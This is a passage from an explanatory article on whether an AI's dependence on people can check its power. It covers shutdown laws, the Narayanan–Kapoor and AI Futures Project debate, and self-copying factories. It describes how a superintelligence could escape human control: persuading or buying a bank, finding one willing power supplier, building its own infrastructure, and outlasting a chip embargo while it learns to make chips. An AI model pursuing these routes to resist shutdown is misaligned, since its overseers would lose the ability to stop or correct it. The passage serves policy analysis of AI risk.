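People could interfere at any of these points by freezing an account, refusing a delivery or disconnecting a building. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed a law requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their systems at will. A developer can shut down a system only on computers it still controls, and this ability is of little use if everyone is afraid to use it because hospitals and banks depend on the same system. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organizations to be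 able to isolate an infected system while keeping essential services running.

### How long the dependence would last

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI's dependence on people can remain a check on its power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on that power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better program still can't open a bank account if the bank won't accept it as a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the limits should lie outside the AI. The check therefore depends partly on policy, because people have to keep the limits in place even when removing them would be profitable.

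The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their belief that such controls are enough if the AI itself doesn't share human aims. One reason for doubt is that the AI may be able to influence limits outside itself. It might persuade the bank, buy it, or find another. An AI's dependence on people in general also doesn't give any particular group a veto. If it needs electricity, it needs only one willing supplier, unless the others can stop that supplier from selling.

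Vinge expected superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure soon, and robots that build robots would be the obvious way to get it. If machines could mine, generate power, make chips and repair each other, people could no longer stop them by refusing to work. Making chips would probably be the hardest of these tasks. A machine that prints the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of specialized firms. Robert Freitas and others designed a self-copying factory for the Moon in a 1980 NASA study, but they expected to send it the parts that were hardest to make, such as computer chips, from Earth.

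A machine that lacked only one such part would still depend on people, but it might run for a long time before the lack stopped it. A data centre that loses power can usually run on batteries for minutes and on diesel generators for a day or two. Chips last much longer. In 2024 Meta trained a model on 16,384 of them for 54 days and counted about 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory. If all these faults had been permanent, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would still be working after seven years.

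People's ability to stop a superintelligence by withholding what its machines need could become weak well before the machines could maintain themselves completely. While people still controlled the power supply, they could stop it within days by cutting off the electricity, provided that they knew where its computers were and agreed to do it. Once the machines controlled their own power supply and could do their own repairs, a refusal to sell them new chips might take years to work, and a superintelligence could use that time to learn how to make chips.
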